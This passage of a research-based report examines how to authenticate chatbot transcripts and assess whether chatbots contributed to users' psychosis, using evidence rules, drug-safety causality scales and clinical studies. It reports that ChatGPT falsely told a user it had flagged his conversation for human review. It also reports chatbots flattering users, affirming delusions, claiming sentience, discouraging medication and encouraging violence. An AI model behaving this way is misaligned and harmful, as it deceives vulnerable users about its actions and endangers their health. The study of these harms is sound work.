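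The case also shows why outside evidence matters, since an authentic transcript can contain false statements by the chatbot. After Brooks realized he had been misled, ChatGPT told him that it was sending the conversation to OpenAI for human review and had already submitted several critical flags. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT had lacked this ability, but the messages were so convincing that he asked the company whether something had changed. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this. A reporter relying on the transcript alone might have written that OpenAI staff received the chatbot's warnings and ignored them.

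Brooks had also contacted OpenAI's support team himself, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. Its replies were mostly generic, and some offered advice on personalization settings. That correspondence is much better evidence of what OpenAI knew, and when, than anything ChatGPT wrote about its own reporting. Google's Gemini helped Brooks break out of the delusion, so Google's records could in principle confirm when that happened.

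OpenAI's response supports the transcript's authenticity. A spokesperson treated the interactions as real, telling Fortune that they were with an earlier version of ChatGPT. Such an acknowledgement is valuable because the company can check its own logs and has an interest in pointing out a forgery.

### The bromide case: no transcript at all

Another well-known case has excellent medical evidence but no transcript of the conversation. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He became psychotic, spent three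 weeks in hospital and recovered.

The laboratory result leaves little doubt about the poisoning, but what ChatGPT told him is uncertain because the doctors never had his chat log. They inferred from the timing that he had used either version 3.5 or version 4.0. He said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, though the doctors add that this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. He might have asked about food, which would make the chatbot's answer a much more serious failure, or he might have asked a general chemistry question and applied the answer to his diet.

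The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. Its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning, and it didn't ask why they wanted to know. The doctors presented this exchange as an illustration and acknowledged that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what their patient had read.

### Why re-running a prompt is weak evidence

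Repeating a question from a transcript shows what a model can produce, but not what it produced for the original user. Chatbots generate replies partly at random, so the same question can get different answers a minute apart. The company may have changed the model since the original conversation. The original reply may also have depended on earlier messages, memory or custom instructions that the person repeating the question doesn't have.

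Selective reporting can make even authentic transcripts misleading. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once and a 36% chance of never seeing it. Two people who each ask 20 times could therefore truthfully report opposite findings about the same model.

A better test uses the same model version, supplies the whole earlier conversation, repeats the question many times and reports every answer. It can estimate how often a reply occurs under those conditions, which helps a company decide whether to fix the problem, but it can't replace the missing transcript.

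### How a provider could sign a transcript

The checks so far require trust in the user, an observer or the company. A digital signature could remove much of the need to trust the user. The provider would publish a public key and use the matching secret key to sign the hash of a conversation. Anyone could then use the public key to confirm that the provider had signed exactly that text, and the check would fail if the user had later changed a word.

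Signing the conversation as a single block would force the user to reveal all of it. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose a conversation has 4,096 messages and the user wants to publish only message 2,731:

1. The provider picks a random number, or salt, for each message. It hashes each message together with its salt, position and time, which gives 4,096 hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 2,048. It repeats this until one hash remains, the root. Because 4,096 is 2¹², this takes 12 rounds.
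3. It signs the root and the total number of messages, and gives the user the signature and the salts.
4. The user publishes message 2,731 with its position, time and salt, the signed root, and 12 other hashes, one for the partner in each round.
5. A reader hashes the message with its details, combines the result with the first of the 12 hashes, hashes again, and carries on through the list. If the final result equals the signed root, the message belongs to the signed conversation.

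In symbols, where H is the hash function, ‖ means joining pieces of data and s₁ to s₁₂ are the 12 partner hashes:

h₀ = H(salt ‖ position ‖ time ‖ message)

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ), for k = 1 to 12

The reader accepts the message if h₁₂ equals the root. When the partner is on the left, the two hashes swap places. With SHA-256, the 12 hashes take up 384 bytes, and the other 4,095 messages stay hidden.

The salts protect the hidden messages from guessing. The first of the 12 hashes belongs to the neighbouring message, 2,732. Without a salt, if that message were "yes", a reader could hash "yes", "no" and thousands of other short answers with likely timestamps until one matched. A random 128-bit salt makes this infeasible because the reader would have to try each guess with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. Each message needs its own salt because publishing a message reveals its salt, and a shared salt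 would expose all the other messages to guessing.

The proof can't show that the hidden messages are harmless or that they leave the published one's meaning unchanged. They might include a request to play a prophet in a novel, or 40 replies urging the user to see a doctor. The signed root stops anyone from swapping those messages later, but doesn't reveal their content. Publishing a longer passage helps and needn't make the proof bigger. A run of 16 neighbouring messages that fills one section of the tree needs only eight additional hashes. When context is seriously in dispute, a trusted reader should check all 4,096 messages in confidence.

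Real conversations need a more elaborate tree because users edit, branch and delete. Xing and colleagues propose hashing each question with its answer, combining the branches of each conversation, and then combining all conversations into one root for the account. Both the user and the provider would sign the root. Deleting a conversation would leave a marker in the tree, so the user couldn't hide the deletion. In their prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text, so storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

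In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes a way for providers to sign the link between a request and its response. Guan notes that a valid signature doesn't prove that the response is true, that the model received no hidden instructions, or that a particular set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) produced it. A provider could sign a false model name, but the user would then have lasting evidence of what the provider had claimed.

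### Whether any provider offers this

No major provider appears to offer signed transcripts. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2023) proposed a ChatGPT download button that would produce a file signed by OpenAI. The software blogger meawoppl (2026) wrote that no major lab signed its outputs. In a proposal for an internet standard (expires February 2027), Flores also states that a person who receives a response cannot establish which model produced it.

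meawoppl blames economics, arguing that customers could pass signed answers around instead of paying for new ones. That is speculation, and there are practical obstacles too. In *Feature request*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one participant pointed out that a company would have to keep its signing key secret across thousands of servers. Another replied that a separate, tightly guarded service could do the signing. A company facing lawsuits over its chatbot's replies may also see little benefit in making them easier to prove.

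A watermark can suggest that a model wrote a passage, but it can't replace other checks because it doesn't show who received the passage, when, or in response to what. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), Google's SynthID system adds a hidden pattern to a model's choice of words, while OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not adopted it.

### Proof without the provider's help

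TLS, the encryption protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, lets a user's browser check that a page came from the provider. But it adds no signature that the user could show to someone else, according to TLSNotary (2025), a project that builds software to provide such proof. The browser and the website share the same secret keys during a visit, so the user could produce a convincing fake afterwards.

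TLSNotary's method prevents this by bringing in a notary, who holds part of the user's side of the keys:

1. The user opens the conversation while the notary's computer helps to run the encrypted connection. Neither can operate it alone.
2. The website sends the conversation. The user's software commits to what it received, fixing the content without showing it to the notary.
3. The notary signs that commitment.
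4. The user hides private passages and gives the rest to a reader, with a proof that it matches the signed commitment.

TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* notes that the website needn't support the process or be told about it. This could work for chatbots today, and Reclaim Protocol, which sells proofs of this general kind, already advertises one for a ChatGPT user's email address and stored memories. The reader has to trust that the notary didn't collude with the user. The proof also shows only what the website displayed on the day of the visit. If the user deleted half the conversation before contacting the notary, the notary would sign a genuine record of what remained.

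Message franking solves a related problem in encrypted messaging, where the company can't read what people send. Facebook introduced it for encrypted Messenger chats in 2016 so that it could check reports of abuse. The sender's app hashes the message with a new random key, puts that key inside the encrypted message, and sends the hash alongside it. Facebook's server then stamps the hash using its own secret key. If the recipient reports the message, Facebook recalculates the hash and checks its stamp, without learning the content of any other message.

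A chatbot provider could adapt this for conversations it promises not to keep. It would stamp each exchange, give the stamp to the user and delete the text. A user who later complained could return the text and the stamp, and the provider could verify them without having stored everyone's conversations. Only the provider can check such a stamp, so a journalist or a court would still have to trust what the provider told them.

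### What American courts require

Courts don't require cryptographic proof that a transcript is authentic. According to Xing and colleagues, prosecutors in *United States v. Rinderknecht* cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries in an affidavit, although no provider had signed them. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. The other side can still argue that it is fake, and the jury decides. Rule 902 lets some records in without a live witness if a qualified person certifies them in writing and the other side gets notice and a fair chance to object.

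| Rule | What supports the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1) | A witness with knowledge | The bookkeeper testifies that the export shows his conversation |
| 901(b)(4) | Distinctive content and circumstances | The messages mention things that few other people knew |
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that a system gives accurate results | An engineer explains how the provider records chats |
| 902(11) | A certificate for regularly kept business records | The provider's records custodian certifies its logs |
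| 902(13) | A certificate that an electronic system gives accurate results | A specialist certifies how the system produced the export |
| 902(14) | A certificate that a digital copy matches the original, usually by its hash | An examiner certifies a copy of the ZIP file |

Rule 901(b)(4) is especially useful when the user has died and can't testify. Rule 902(14) helps someone who calculated a hash on the first day, but the certificate covers only the copying. If the bookkeeper's sister had edited the export first, an examiner could honestly certify a perfect copy of her edited file. The twelve ChatGPT cases in San Francisco are in state court, where California's own Evidence Code applies, though its basic test for authenticity is similar to the federal one.

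To be admitted as evidence, an authenticated transcript must also be relevant and satisfy the rules on hearsay (statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true). *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) argues that a party offering machine-generated text should also show that the process behind it was valid, citing the *Daubert* standard for expert evidence and a proposed Rule 707. Such a requirement makes most sense when a party wants the court to accept the machine's answer as correct. In a typical harm case, the plaintiff wants to prove only that the user read certain words, and may argue that those words were false.

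Federal courts deal with missing context through Federal Rule of Evidence 106. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require it to introduce any other part that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. OpenAI has complained that the excerpts quoted in the Raine family's lawsuit lack context, and a plaintiff who has kept the whole export can best answer that complaint.

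## Judging whether the chatbot contributed to one person's harm

Even if a transcript is genuine and complete, and a hospital has confirmed that the user became psychotic, the chatbot may have had nothing to do with the illness. People in the early stages of mania sleep little, talk constantly and make many plans, and a chatbot will answer them at any hour. The illness could therefore be the reason the user sent thousands of messages.

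A separate factor can also explain both the harm and the chatbot use. Someone who takes cocaine or goes several nights without sleep may become psychotic and may also spend those nights talking to a chatbot. Grief can make a person ill and also lead them to a chatbot for company. All of these histories can produce similar transcripts, in which a person's odd beliefs grow odder over several weeks and the chatbot agrees with them.

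### Two tools from drug safety

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because patients often fall ill after taking a medicine that didn't cause the illness. Regulators call any harm that follows use of a product an *adverse event*, whether or not the product caused it. A *causality assessment* is a structured judgement of how likely the product is to have contributed to one person's harm. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) reviews more than a dozen methods and finds that none has become the accepted standard. The two most common are the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo score.

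The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden gave the WHO-UMC system its name. An assessor reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories:

| Category | What the assessor needs to find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response to stopping, and a specific, recognisable medical event; if necessary, the event also returns on resuming |
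| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, a reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another illness or drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | An event that needs more data, or data still under examination |
| Unassessable | Missing or contradictory information that nobody can supplement |

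The Naranjo score replaces this overall judgement with ten questions. An answer of "don't know" always scores 0. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

| Question | Yes | No | Use with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | Not yet |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Works well |
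| 3. Did the person improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | Works, but treatment often starts at the same time |
| 4. Did the event return on resuming? | +2 | −1 | Only if the person resumes unprompted |
| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Works, and matters most |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No real equivalent |
| 7. Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
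| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Weak, because illness can increase use |
| 9. Has the person reacted this way to a similar drug? | +1 | 0 | Works for other chatbots |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Disputed for mental illness |

Experienced assessors often disagree. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four specialists judged 48 suspected drug reactions, with two specialists using each method on each case. Pairs using the WHO-UMC system chose the same category in 34 cases, for a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.61. Pairs using a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo questions agreed in only 22, for a kappa of 0.27. Whichever method they used, one specialist tended to choose "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely". The specialists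 were also unsure how to use the flowchart when the patient had died, which would be a serious drawback in cases of suicide.

Assessors will probably disagree even more about chatbots than about drugs, because chatbots have no established list of side effects. At least two people should therefore judge each case independently and publish their reasons along with the category they assign.

### Applying the criteria to a chatbot

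Timing is easier to establish for a chatbot than for most drugs, because an account export gives a time for each message. But almost everything that happens to a regular user happens after they have used a chatbot. Among the Human Line reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. The assessor should therefore date the change in use, such as the first all-night conversation, and compare it with the first sign of illness. Messages at 2, 3, 4 and 5 a.m. also show that the user was awake for much of the night, though a gap between messages doesn't show that they slept.

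The assessor also has to decide how long after a conversation an event still counts. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, which applies the WHO-UMC criteria to a treatment that isn't a drug, counts body-wide reactions as related in time only if they happened during or immediately after the procedure. That limit would be too short for a belief that develops over weeks. The assessor should write down their limit before reading the case, so that they can't stretch it to fit the events.

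Improvement after a person stops using the chatbot is harder to interpret. A hospital may take away a patient's phone, give an antipsychotic drug and restore normal sleep within the same few days. If the patient recovers, nobody can tell which change helped. The strongest evidence would come from a person who stopped using the chatbot, changed nothing else and recovered quickly.

If symptoms return when a patient resumes a drug, that is strong evidence that the drug caused them. Doctors sometimes restart a drug deliberately to test this, when the patient needs it and the reaction was mild. Those conditions usually don't hold for chatbots, because few people have a medical need for a particular chatbot and a second psychotic episode can lead to divorce, job loss or death. Clinicians should not ask a patient to resume using a chatbot merely to find out whether it made them ill, even if the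 patient consents, since a recovering patient may underestimate the danger. But many people go back on their own, and an assessor can use what happens next as evidence.

Counting hours or messages gives a rough measure of a person's exposure to the chatbot, but mania itself makes people write more. An increase in messages after the first symptoms is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm.

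To find other causes, an assessor needs to interview the person as well as read the transcript. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists take a "technological history" by asking which systems a patient uses, at what hours, and how this affects their sleep. The history also covers whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it is conscious, and what happened during any break from it. The assessor also needs the ordinary psychiatric history, including drugs, medication, bereavement and illness in the family.

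Objective confirmation is difficult for a different reason. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes an AI system that helps with Naranjo scoring. Its instructions class all psychiatric disorders as symptoms that patients report, not as signs that others can observe, so these disorders get no points on question 10, which asks about objective evidence. This rule is strict, since nurses can see that a patient hasn't slept and can't stop talking, but such observations don't confirm what caused the illness.

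An assessor who follows that rule and gets no points from questions 1, 6 and 7 can award a chatbot case at most 9 points, and at most 7 unless symptoms return when the person resumes using the chatbot. A case can therefore reach "definite" only if the person relapses after resuming use and every other usable answer also supports the chatbot as a cause. The WHO-UMC system's "certain" category is even harder to reach, because mania and psychosis are not specific to chatbot use.

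Neither tool includes a question about what the chatbot wrote, because both were designed to assess harm from drugs. An assessor should add a question about whether the chatbot introduced or strengthened a belief, or recommended an action, before the person adopted it. If a user proposes stopping lithium, the chatbot approves, and he throws the tablets away ten minutes later, the sequence is strong evidence that the chatbot contributed to that decision. The evidence is weaker if he had thrown them away before the chatbot replied. Researchers have begun to study such sequences by coding donated transcripts message by message.

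### One case, scored twice

The invented bookkeeper's case shows how much one fact can matter. Suppose an assessor has his complete chat export and his hospital letter, but hasn't yet read the letter's last page. The bookkeeper opened his account in week one and first wrote about the hidden code in week two. The letter records a manic episode in week six, with no earlier mental illness, a negative drug test and normal blood results. His family took his phone in week seven, when he entered hospital, and a month later he no longer believed in the code.

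The assessor gives him 2 points for timing, 1 for improving after he stopped and 2 for the absence of other known causes. The total is 5, just enough for "probable". The last page then reveals that he had been sleeping three hours a night for two weeks before he opened the account. The result now depends on what the sleeplessness was:

| | Before the last page | Lost sleep was a separate cause | Lost sleep was the start of the mania |
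|---|---|---|---|
| Event followed use | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Improved after stopping | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Other possible causes | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| The other seven questions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **2** | **−1** |
| Naranjo category | Probable | Possible | Doubtful |
| WHO-UMC category | Probable | Possible | Unlikely |

A strict colleague might have started at "possible", because a first manic episode can begin without any obvious trigger. The colleague would also question the point given for improvement, since the man was receiving medication by then.

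The answer also depends on which event the assessor is judging. If the mania began before he opened the account, the chatbot didn't start it but could still have made it worse. If the assessor judges the worsening instead of the onset, the event followed chatbot use, so the total returns to 2, or "possible". And if the family discovered that he had spent those sleepless nights talking to a different chatbot, the lost sleep would no longer be a clear alternative to chatbot harm, because that chatbot could have harmed him by keeping him awake.

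These categories are an ordered scale, not calculated probabilities. A score of 5 doesn't mean the chance of a causal link is above 50%, so a lawyer shouldn't present "probable" as meeting the civil standard of proof.

### What clinicians have documented

Clinicians have published a few detailed case reports and at least two searches of hospital records. The case reports sometimes include transcripts, but each describes only one person. The searches cover many patients but don't show what the chatbots wrote.

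| Source | Patients | Transcript | Diagnosis | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues | 1 | Extensive chat logs | Unspecified psychosis | Relapse after three months |
| Shah and Morrin | 1 | One conversation | Substance-induced mania with psychosis | Through a second, six-week admission |
| Olsen and colleagues | 38 | None | Clinical notes, with varied conditions | None reported |
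| Bergson and colleagues | 28 | None | Recorded psychotic disorder | None reported |

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot at first warned her that it couldn't replace him. During another sleepless night, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, where she recovered on medication within a week.

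Her doctors concluded from the logs that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions. But she had also been taking a prescription stimulant, had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking. She relapsed three months later, after resuming ChatGPT but also restarting the stimulant, stopping her antipsychotic and losing sleep while travelling. She found the newer model "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. The doctors accept this as evidence that the chatbot's role was more coincidental.

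A literal scoring gives Ms. A's case 2 points for timing, 1 for recovery and 2 for the relapse, and subtracts 1 for other causes. The total is 4, the top of the "possible" range, but half of it comes from a relapse with several other explanations. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause, which is compatible with it having contributed.

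Drugs are the most likely cause of the psychosis that Shah and Morrin (2026) report in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his thirties took a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and played down the possibility of mania. His doctors banned chatbot use, but he also received an antipsychotic and began sleeping again, so we can't tell from his improvement whether the ban helped. Shah and Morrin call any contribution by the chatbot to his illness speculative.

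The evidence is stronger that the chatbot contributed to the man's refusal of medication. The transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging use of the antipsychotic olanzapine, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug in the emergency department. An assessor could reasonably rate the chatbot's contribution to the refusal as probable and its contribution to the mania as no more than possible. Assessing each event separately often gives a clearer answer than asking whether the chatbot caused "the breakdown".

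The Danish student who thought he could protect Europe from tariffs had fewer obvious risk factors, though serious illness in his family had put him under strain. His psychiatrist read the full chat log only months after he left hospital, and it showed his grandiose beliefs clearly enough to settle the diagnosis as mania. He had kept using ChatGPT on the ward while his symptoms seemed to ease, but he later said that he was still psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out. The timing of his recovery is therefore little evidence for or against the chatbot having contributed. His doctors concede that they can't know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they share his view that he wouldn't have become ill.

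The harm described in other reports also has strong alternative explanations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages, including replies that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a mild fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, which can point to a physical illness. The patient in *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) had a substance-induced psychosis at the same time.

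For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 of these patients, including 11 with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

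The Danish doctors hadn't asked every patient about chatbots, so the count of 38 doesn't measure how common the harm was. The study also doesn't document a direct causal link, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Østergaard still argues in that piece that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That claim is defensible as a precaution, but these notes could not establish it.

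Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre. Among those with a recorded psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose notes described chatbot use that worsened their psychosis. They then classified what the chatbot had apparently done:

- In 18 cases it amplified existing symptoms.
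- In 6 it became the object of a delusion.
- In 3 it set off symptoms in someone previously healthy.
- One case fitted no category.

None of the 28 fell into a further category, "coauthor", for harmful stories that a patient and chatbot develop together. This may be because the researchers had no transcripts, and such collaboration is hard to recognise from a doctor's summary. They also selected patients whose notes already described a worsening, so the study can't test whether the chatbots were responsible for it. It does suggest that clinicians more often see chatbots aggravate an illness than start one. Even that distinction is hard to make from written accounts. When Morrin and colleagues had raters judge whether each Human Line report described the first appearance of a new illness, agreement was only 0.35.

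### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Many clinicians object that the popular name, "AI psychosis", implies a cause before anyone has investigated it. Pierre, who has treated a handful of such patients, prefers "AI-associated psychosis" (UCSF, 2026). *The Parallel Consultation* calls even that term a description rather than an established diagnosis, and considers the evidence too weak to show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

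There is a serious case for treating the condition as distinct. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that a recognised name could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers common criteria and put pressure on companies to act. The reported cases also look unusual. Delusions dominate, hallucinations are rare, and the chatbot helps to build the delusion, whereas a television can only feature in it. The closest existing idea may be *folie à deux*, in which one person adopts another's delusion.

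Existing diagnoses may already be adequate. Doctors can diagnose mania or a brief psychotic disorder and record chatbot use as a contributing stress, as they would a bereavement. Au Yeung and colleagues also warn that a new label could stigmatise patients, draw attention away from eating disorders and compulsive use, and change how people who read about it online interpret their own experiences. A separate diagnosis would be more convincing if these patients had a different course of illness or needed different treatment, which a few case reports can't show.

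*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a broader term for unintended harm that follows interaction with a digital system, covering dependence and social withdrawal as well as psychosis. Its definition requires only a link in time, not proof that the interaction caused the harm. That definition suits a reporting form, because staff need to record events before they understand them, and later analysis may find patterns across many reports. It is too broad for a research study, which would have to separate a teenager's dependence on a companion app from a man's first manic episode.

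Psychiatrists accept some diagnoses that name a cause. The man in Shah and Morrin's report received a diagnosis of substance-induced mania because doctors have long experience with the effects of such drugs and his symptoms began soon after he took them. A diagnosis of "AI-induced" mania would need comparable evidence. Until that evidence exists, a clinician can write "manic episode during heavy chatbot use" and explain the suspected contribution separately.

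### From a general effect to one person

Experiments can provide some of that evidence. One kind tests the models, as Psychosis-bench does by simulating conversations with deluded users. Au Yeung and colleagues report that every model tested reinforced the delusions to some degree, and on average the models offered safety interventions in only about 40% of the turns that called for them. These results support the suspected mechanism but don't show that anyone became ill.

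Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment on people, which *Science* published in 2026. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* summarises findings of this kind, in which flattering replies made users more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, though users preferred and trusted such replies. Random assignment prevents people who were already unwell from sorting themselves into the flattering group. But greater confidence after an argument with a friend is very different from a delusion.

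A randomised trial with psychosis itself as the outcome would be unethical and enormous. Suppose 2 people in 10,000 have a first episode each year, the invented rate used earlier, and heavy chatbot use raises that to 3. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold, researchers would need to follow about 390,000 people in each group for a year.

Long-term observational studies are more realistic. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites surveys that link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, and notes that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may come before a crisis. A single survey can't show the order of events. A study that recorded sleep, mood and chatbot use every week, starting while people were well, could show which changed first. It would still have to account for bereavements, drug use and other events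 that might change all three.

Even a well-established general effect wouldn't settle an individual case. With the same invented rates, 100,000 heavy users would have 30 first episodes a year, of which 20 would have happened anyway. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the chance that a particular one is among the extra 10 is one in three. In general, where RR is the risk among heavy users divided by the risk among similar people who aren't:

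share of cases that are extra = (RR − 1) / RR

Here RR is 1.5, which gives 33%. The share exceeds half only when the risk more than doubles, so some American courts have treated a doubled risk as a threshold when a plaintiff relies on group evidence. The formula can understate a chatbot's role because it counts only extra episodes and omits those the chatbot hastened or worsened. Facts about the person can also change the estimate substantially. A family history of bipolar disorder might lower it, while a transcript in which the chatbot urges a healthy user to stay awake might raise it.

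A study that found no average effect also wouldn't settle whether a chatbot contributed to one person's harm. If chatbots triggered psychosis in ten people and prevented ten other episodes by persuading users to see a doctor in time, the total number of episodes would stay the same, even though the first ten people had been harmed.

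## Collecting transcripts from people who report harm

A case report covers one patient, so it can't show whether chatbots behave similarly with different people in trouble. Researchers need transcripts from many users to find that out, and people who believe a chatbot harmed them are the obvious ones to ask. In *data donation*, users give researchers their own transcripts with informed consent.

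### Nineteen donors

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on transcripts from people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University recruited them from September 2025 to January 2026, by survey and through the Human Line Project. Some participants' stories had already appeared in the press. The university's ethics committee approved the study. Before the analysis, software searched the transcripts for names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details and replaced them with invented ones. After exclusions, the team had 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users.

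These totals are easy to misreport. Harrison Dupré, in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, writes that chatbots claimed to be sentient in "all 19 conversations". The study covered 19 users, not 19 conversations, and chatbots made such claims to 18 of them.

One user donated 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, while five donated a single conversation each. The study's main percentages are averages across users, so that the heaviest user doesn't dominate them. Eight users sent PDF or Word files, which lacked message times and model names. Of the messages whose model was known, 81% came from conversations with GPT-4o, so the study mostly describes one model that was notorious for flattery.

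The way the team found its donors also shaped the collection. Futurism describes the Human Line Project as a grassroots advocacy organisation. Its moderators invited researchers and journalists to meet members who wanted to share their stories, and Michigan Public reports that early members spent a lot of time poring over chatbot transcripts. This may have influenced who came forward and which conversations they considered important, though it can't have changed what a chatbot wrote months earlier. The project's founder told Harrison Dupré that the results matched the 350 cases his group had received, but this is weak confirmation because many of the transcripts came through his group.

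The researchers are still recruiting through the website of their group, SPIRALS, with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" An appeal like this produces the same selection bias as a support group's web form.

### How a language model labelled the messages

The team defined 28 behaviours, which it called codes: 18 for the chatbot and 10 for the user. They cover flattery, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, mental health, and self-harm or violence. The labelling took five steps:

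1. The team turned each file into a single sequence of messages. Where a ChatGPT export held several branches, it kept one and left out the rest, along with hidden system messages.
2. It gave a language model one message, some earlier messages for context, and the definition of one code, with examples.
3. The model explained its judgement, quoted the words that supported it, and gave a score from 0 (clearly absent) to 10 (unmistakable).
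4. The message counted as showing the behaviour if its score reached a cut-off, which was 7 for 16 of the codes and 9 for the other 12. All the codes about self-harm and violence used 9.
5. Researchers judged a sample of the messages themselves and compared their answers with the model's.

The sample contained 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. The model had marked half of them as matches, and the other half were chosen at random. Three researchers judged each message without seeing the model's answer, which matched the majority's judgment on 436 messages, or 77.9%.

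Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The model answered "yes" for 53% of the messages and the human majority for 34%, so two judges answering at random in those proportions would still agree about 49% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the agreement score that the study uses here, removes this effect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model scored 0.566 in the study, a little over half of the possible improvement on chance. A related score for agreement among the researchers themselves was 0.613, so the model did nearly as well as could be expected, given that people who knew the codes well often disagreed about them. All the raters were the study's own authors, and outsiders might have agreed less.

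The model's mistakes mostly went in one direction. Across the whole sample, it wrongly flagged 116 messages and missed only 8. In the random half, which better represents ordinary messages in the collection, it flagged 49 where the researchers found 25. The study's percentages for many behaviours are therefore probably too high, although the error varied greatly from code to code:

| What the chatbot did | Flagged by the model | Confirmed by the human majority |
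|---|---|---|
| Claimed or implied sentience | 14 | 13 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 12 | 11 |
| Discouraged self-harm | 10 | 7 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user | 13 | 4 |
| Encouraged or enabled violence | 10 | 3 |

With only 20 messages per code, each of these results is rough. The finding that chatbots claimed to be sentient is still much more reliable than the finding that they called users' ideas historic.

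Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, because these messages were so serious. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (62%). This removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages the model had missed, such as a suicidal message written in euphemisms.

### What the conversations contained

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some kind of flattery, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 of them expressed romantic interest in it at least five times. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. The chatbot may often have been encouraging the user, but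 a user and chatbot role-playing a love story would produce the same pattern, whichever of them started it.

The study also examined which messages came before long stretches of further conversation, using a separate regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × share of conversation completed + error

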